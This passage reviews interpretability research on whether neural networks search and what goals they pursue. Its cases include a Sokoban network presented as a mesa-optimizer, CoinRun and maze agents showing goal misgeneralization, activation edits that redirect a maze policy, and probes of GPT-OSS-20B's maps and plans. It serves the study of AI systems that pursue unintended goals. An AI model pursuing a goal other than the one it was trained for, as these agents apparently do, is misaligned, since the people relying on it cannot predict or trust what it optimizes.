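The network clearly generates candidates, since it holds two routes at once in the equal-route level. Its kernels also do much of the predicting, because they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, and their negative values rule out pushes into walls. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only parts of a transition model. The box kernels don't encode the condition that an agent must be able to reach the square on a box's left to push it right, though Bush and colleagues' examples suggest that the network accounts for this elsewhere. Inhibition between channels selects among the candidates.

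Evaluation is the doubtful part of the search procedure. To test it, the team built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of seven, and set the network's starting activations so that each route lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, because that route reached the target with stronger activation. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two, the network chose the shorter. It usually takes the shorter route because that route usually connects to the target first, and it does not seem to compare the routes' lengths.

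This is a good reason to call the process spreading activation instead of search. Water poured into a maze fills the corridors and comes out at the exit, although nothing has compared the routes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network that works similarly, spreading positive values from the start and the goal, and negative values from dead ends, until only the path remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but its mazes have only one path between any two points, so there was never more than one successful route to compare.

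However, water has to flow through the real maze, whereas the DRC spreads activation over a representation of the board before any box has moved. The activation follows the consequences of possible pushes and retreats from those that fail. Breadth-first search also expands outward from a starting point, and it stops when it first reaches the goal. Because it explores nearer places first, it finds a shortest route without comparing finished routes, and computer scientists still call it search. Martinet's simulated rats used a similar spreading signal to find their detours.

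"Search" is therefore a fair description of how the DRC finds a route for a box, if it means searching for a route that works. There is much weaker evidence that the network ranks working routes by how good they are. Researchers could test this better by training a DRC on levels where targets have different values, then giving it a level where it can push a box to a nearby target worth 1 or a distant one worth 3. If the network always selects the first route that connects the box to a target, it should choose the nearby one. If it learned to choose the distant one, researchers could look for where in the network the higher value overrides the nearby route's advantage of connecting first.

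Parallel spreading also explains why the DRC's thinking time depends on solution length but hardly on the number of positions A\* examines. The DRC extends many routes at once, so it needs more time for longer routes but little more for additional ones. Thinking time alone can't show whether the network is searching this way or gradually refining a single plan.

The account is less complete for whole levels, where much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way. Bush and colleagues show plans that first send two boxes to the same target and then redirect one of them, so the network resolves some conflicts. But Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it picks. Neither study shows the network comparing two complete solutions to a level.

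### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the team's earlier study, already presented the DRC as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search, and a commenter asked whether the network might instead use its extra time to extract more complex features of the current board. Evidence from the path channels and kernels addresses much of this objection. The 2025 paper concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and gives this network as an example.

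The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues point to the activations in the path channels, which they compare to a Q function. A Q function gives the value of each action in each state. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread along routes, and the network tends to follow the route with the stronger activation. But a true Q function would predict reward, and every move in training carries a penalty of 0.1. The 13-square route needs six more pushes than the seven-square route, so its value should be at least 0.6 lower. The path channels don't represent this penalty. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, uses the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

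The paper treats the missing cost as a harmless difference between the network's internal values and its training reward, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. Breadth-first search also assigns no cost to length, yet it reliably finds short routes. Training may have built the preference for short routes into the order in which the DRC explores, making a separate cost mostly unnecessary. The longer route won only after the researchers gave it a head start. The network also has an output that predicts future reward, and the researchers suspect that it counts active squares in the path channels. If so, this output does take length into account.

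The claim therefore depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". If activation anchored at the targets counts as an objective, the DRC is a good example of a mesa-optimizer. A stricter reading would require a separate criterion that the network applies to each plan, and nobody has yet identified one in the DRC.

### A transformer that works backward from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports a simpler backward procedure in a network that has no grid and does not repeat its layers. The network is a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters, trained on branching trees of 16 nodes. Its input lists the links in a tree, then the goal, which is a node at the end of a branch, and then the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, and it did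 so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D and B→E, and the goal is E. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it, so the entry for E also contains B. The second layer looks up E and copies B to the position where the model will write its answer. The third looks up B and copies A. Since the model is starting from A, it can now identify B as the next node on the way to E. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that perform these lookups *deduction heads*. The five layers after the first can climb at most five levels.

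To test this account, the researchers replaced each head's output with the output the same head produced on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level above the goal. If the head's output represents only that node, the swap should make no difference. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. This method, called *causal scrubbing*, is stricter than ordinary activation patching because it tests what the activations represent as well as whether they affect the model's output.

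For longer paths, the model builds several pieces in parallel, stores them at input positions it no longer needs, and then joins them. Disrupting these pieces had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones. The last two layers also contain a cruder rule that favours any next node that isn't a dead end.

The evidence for this circuit is very good, but the circuit does less searching than the DRC. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so a model working backward from the goal can find the branch that leads there without comparing it with others.

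In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study graphs with one-way links, where a search can meet dead ends and loops. They proved that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out each step of a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. They also proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) links ahead when choosing a step. With six layers it can look nine links ahead, while Brinkmann's deduction heads can climb five levels. An investigator who assumes that a plan advances one step per layer could miss a procedure whose reach nearly doubles with each extra layer.

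### Reading larger networks

The DRC has 1.28 million parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often study. A network's weights get much harder to explain as it grows. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that studies of language models have mostly explained simpler algorithms than the DRC's. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found features for a planned rhyme, may be a larger explanation overall, but each part describes what happened on a particular prompt. An explanation of a DRC kernel applies to every board because the kernel's weights are the same each time.

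Automation could reduce this work. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections while preserving a chosen behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the program recovered known circuits for other behaviours without a new search, although searching separately for each behaviour produced smaller circuits. Researchers would still have to work out what the remaining connections compute.

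Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how much of the investigation AI agents could do. They gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' question, but withheld the answers and disabled internet access. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the original study's 11 main findings, though the paper may have been in their models' training data. They were better at finding what the network represents than at intervening on its plans or explaining how it forms them, and they did not discover that it plans both forward and backward.

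## Finding the goal that a search serves

In their talk on the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues give two research aims: telling reliably whether a network is an optimizer, and identifying its true goal. Showing that a network is an optimizer doesn't reveal its goal, because the mechanism that extends routes across a Sokoban board would work just as well if the routes ended at red squares instead of targets.

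### Two goals with the same training record

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze. At the first fork, going up leads to the top-right corner and going right leads to the bottom-right corner. In every training maze, the cheese is in the top-right corner. An agent that seeks cheese and an agent that seeks the top-right corner both go up, and both earn full reward. In a new maze with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the cheese-seeking agent goes right, while the corner-seeking agent still goes up.

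More training data of the same kind wouldn't help. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use Bayes' rule to infer a goal R from a route τ:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R)

Suppose we start out 80% sure that the agent seeks cheese and 20% sure that it seeks the corner, and that either kind of agent follows its goal at the fork 90% of the time. In a training maze, going up serves both goals, so the two likelihoods are equal and the odds stay at 80 to 20, even after a million mazes. In the new maze, going up serves only the corner goal. If the agent goes up there, the cheese goal gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the corner goal gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This one trip raises the probability of the corner goal from 20% to 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 69%.

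Some differences between goals don't matter. If we double the value of each box in the little maze and then add 5, the values change from 4, 1, 3 and 0 to 13, 7, 11 and 5, but the agent makes the same choices. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such numbers have meaning only through the preferences they express. An investigator therefore needs to find out how the agent ranks outcomes, including those it never had to choose between in training.

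Langosco and colleagues trained several agents that turned out to have the wrong goals. In CoinRun, a video game about running and jumping, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what it was trained for. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

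In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

CoinRun also showed that one agent can contain conflicting evidence about its goal. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic rated highest. So finding an estimate of value inside an agent doesn't establish that its actions serve that value.

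### A cheese signal that researchers could move

Langosco and colleagues also trained a set of maze networks that differed in how far the cheese could be from the top-right corner during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the one trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. An agent that went to the corner and stopped would often have missed the cheese in training. Even so, when the cheese was elsewhere in the maze, this network sometimes headed for the top right instead of the cheese.

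Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner fork at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. One of them, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. They concluded that the network has several goals and that circumstances determine which one it pursues.

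They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through its 15 convolutional layers, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. By inspection, they found that 11 of these channels are active where the cheese is. When they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the activations came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, the preferred move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though they seem to carry some other information too.

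Next, they removed the dependence on a second maze. They set a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 activations at that stage, to a large positive value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they used the average probability per move along the direct path to the chosen square:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct moves. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per move, the network would have only about a 1.3% chance of reaching a square ten moves away without a wrong move, and at 0.695 about 2.6%. The edits worked worst for squares far from the usual path to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in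 ways the team hadn't found.

It's also unclear whether the edit changed a goal or a belief. If you convince a hungry person that a restaurant has moved, they will walk to a different street, but they still want dinner. Channel 55 may similarly give the rest of the network the cheese's location. An edit that changed the goal would have to make the network go to something else, such as a gem, while it still represented the cheese in the right place.

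Nobody has shown that this network searches. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Mini and colleagues tested how the network represents the cheese, but not whether it generates routes and compares their results. TurnTrout records in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that the team asked readers, before releasing its findings, to predict whether the network "plans" over a single mesa-objective. The findings count against a single objective but don't settle whether the network plans.

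A later analysis, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, found channels near the end of the same network that each favour a direction. Channel 121, for instance, roughly favours going up. At forks where this channel was strongly active and the cheese was outside the region where it appeared in training, the network went up 95% of the time, although the cheese lay that way only 39% of the time. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, switching the channel off raised the share in which the network found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The post's hypothesis is that many such components favour different moves and the last layers add up their contributions. Something earlier in the network still has to work out which way the cheese or the corner lies. But the mazes have no loops, so the network never has to compare two routes to the same place.

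### When the agent's map is wrong

Suppose an agent in the little maze wants the most valuable box but wrongly believes the two rooms have swapped contents. It turns right, expecting a 4, and finds a 3. Its choice was right for the maze it believed it was in. Another agent turns left out of habit and gets the 4. If we judged them by their rewards, we would call the second agent goal-directed and the first one not.

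To avoid this mistake, an investigator has to estimate what the agent believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received the full grid as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal square. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from empty rooms to mazes.

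The first tests looked at behaviour. The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It never erred in empty rooms, but its success rate fell to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently not relying on a simple rule such as "the goal is usually at the top right".

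They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. Each probe predicted whether a square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids its accuracy reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry, and the probe often marked several squares around the goal, though its top prediction was on average less than two squares off.

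Since the grid was in the prompt, decoding it doesn't show that the model had worked anything out. *Before the Choice* (2026) dropped a planned test of foresight for a similar reason. The test was to decode where a rejected path would have ended, but in all 300 trial problems the answer was the smallest reward printed in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues instead use their decoded map to estimate what the model believes when it moves.

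On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the model's moves fit the real grid even better, at about 87% on average across the five grid sizes. If the model had been acting on the decoded map, we would expect its moves to fit that map better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the fit to the decoded map is lower because they reduced a blurry map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the fit rose above that of the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct. In an empty room, about half of all moves bring an agent closer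 to a goal placed at random, so many mistakes would count as correct even on a meaningless map. A good control would be to score the same moves against maps decoded from other grids.

The last part of the study looked for plans. A decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5% of the time from activations recorded afterwards. On longer sequences it did better with the earlier activations, getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases.

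Random guessing among four directions would get five moves right 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵). But someone who knew only that the goal was above and to the right could guess between two directions each time, and would be right about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) if the moves were an even mix. Guessing that the agent will keep going straight might do better still. So there is good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but only weak evidence of a plan several moves long.

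### Tests based on what goals do

Abel and Ho propose two properties that most formal accounts of goals share. Goals control rational action, and they combine with other goals and with knowledge about the world. Abel and Ho don't present these properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, so passing tests based on them is evidence that a network has a goal but doesn't prove it.

The first property suggests testing whether a goal can override a habit. Arghal and colleagues did something close to this by adding a key to their grids. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. In a third set of grids, which had two equally short paths to the goal, the model picked up a useless key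 on one of them 67.3% of the time. Taking that path isn't a mistake in itself, but the model reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal in the prompt controlled most of the model's behavior but didn't completely override its tendency to pick up keys.

Combining two goals is a harder test, because combining the behaviours that serve them often gives the wrong result. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat and three pieces of cheese. A big piece is six squares straight ahead, a blue piece is one square ahead and one to the left, and a pink piece is one square ahead and one to the right. The rat has learned to collect the blue and big pieces in some trials and the pink and big pieces in others, and now it should collect all three.

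If the rat averages the two behaviours, it walks straight ahead and misses both small pieces. If it performs one and then goes back for the missing piece, it needs 14 moves. If it combines the goals before working out a route, it goes from blue to pink to big in ten moves. An experimenter can give a network the same kind of problem by training it on each pair and then asking for all three without further training.

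Outcome devaluation tests whether a goal combines with new knowledge about what an outcome is worth. An experimenter could also test other kinds of knowledge, for example by telling an agent that a corridor on the left is closed. The agent should then find another route if it is after the blue cheese, but keep its route if it is after the pink cheese. If it changes its route in both cases, the new information may just have disturbed it. As in the earlier maze tests, the experimenter should hold some combinations back from training.

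### The objection that goals are not inside the agent

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a chosen model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. In their view, there may be no such property for any of these methods to find.

They argue that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse running toward cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always draw a finer distinction. They also argue that different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

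Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Because the classifiers did no better than chance, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Its tasks only required the networks to sort points into two groups, so there were no future outcomes for them to pursue. Goals are also hard to find in raw weights, because two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order. Mini and colleagues found their cheese channels by looking at the activations of one network, and didn't need the same channels to exist in any other.

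An investigator can best answer the philosophical arguments by making a narrower claim. They can name the alternatives, such as cheese and the top-right corner, and ask which one a particular network uses to choose between predicted futures. That question can have a clear answer even if there is no answer to whether a network that never gets hungry seeks cheese or an end to hunger. The yellow mouse isn't a problem either, since the investigator can report that it seeks yellow things, as Langosco's agent apparently did. If no experiment can distinguish two descriptions of a goal, the investigator should leave open which is right.

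Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers are clear about their assumptions. But part of their objection still holds. They cite a study of mice whose neurons tracked progress through a task, and they take it to mean that the mice could reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If a network works like this, failing to find a goal inside it wouldn't make its behaviour any less effective or dangerous. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead. This is sensible, but a simulation can distinguish two goals only if it includes a situation where they lead to different actions, and training has the same problem.

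### Changing the target of a search

The strongest test of a suspected goal representation is to change only that representation and see whether the whole plan changes to serve the new goal. The Sokoban network would be a good place to try this, because Taufeeque and colleagues report that some of its channels track target squares. An experimenter could move the activation that marks a target to a different square and hold it there while the network still receives the real board.

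If those channels supply the end point of the search, a new route should start growing backward from the new square and the old route should fade. The plan should go around walls that matter only for the new target, and earlier pushes should change to suit the later ones. A changed first move would be much weaker evidence, since many kinds of edit can cause one. The experimenter should also check that the network still represents the walls and boxes correctly, and that an edit of the same size to an irrelevant object doesn't have the same effect.

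Even this experiment might only change the network's belief about where the target is. To test the goal itself, the experimenter needs two kinds of object that the network can see and could pursue. Suppose an agent searches the little maze for the most valuable box, and an edit is supposed to make it search for a red box instead. The experimenter should apply the same edit in many mazes. If the edit changes the goal, the agent should turn left when the red box is in room A and right when it is in room B, and its estimates of what each box contains should stay the same. An edit that only promotes one action would send the agent the same way every time.

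Researchers have tried parts of this test. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues changed a whole route by editing one activation, but the effect was partial, and they didn't decode a plan to see whether it had reorganised. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt with GPT-OSS-20B, patching in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid's text or just before the model answered. Patching every layer at the grid's text is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't isolate a goal.

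The rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to redirecting a search toward a new goal, because changing the planned word also changed the words before it, but they didn't show a search. The evidence of search is much stronger in the Sokoban network, but there Bush and colleagues edited parts of the plan and not its target. In *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers can redirect a transformer trained to solve mazes so that it acts sensibly toward different goals.
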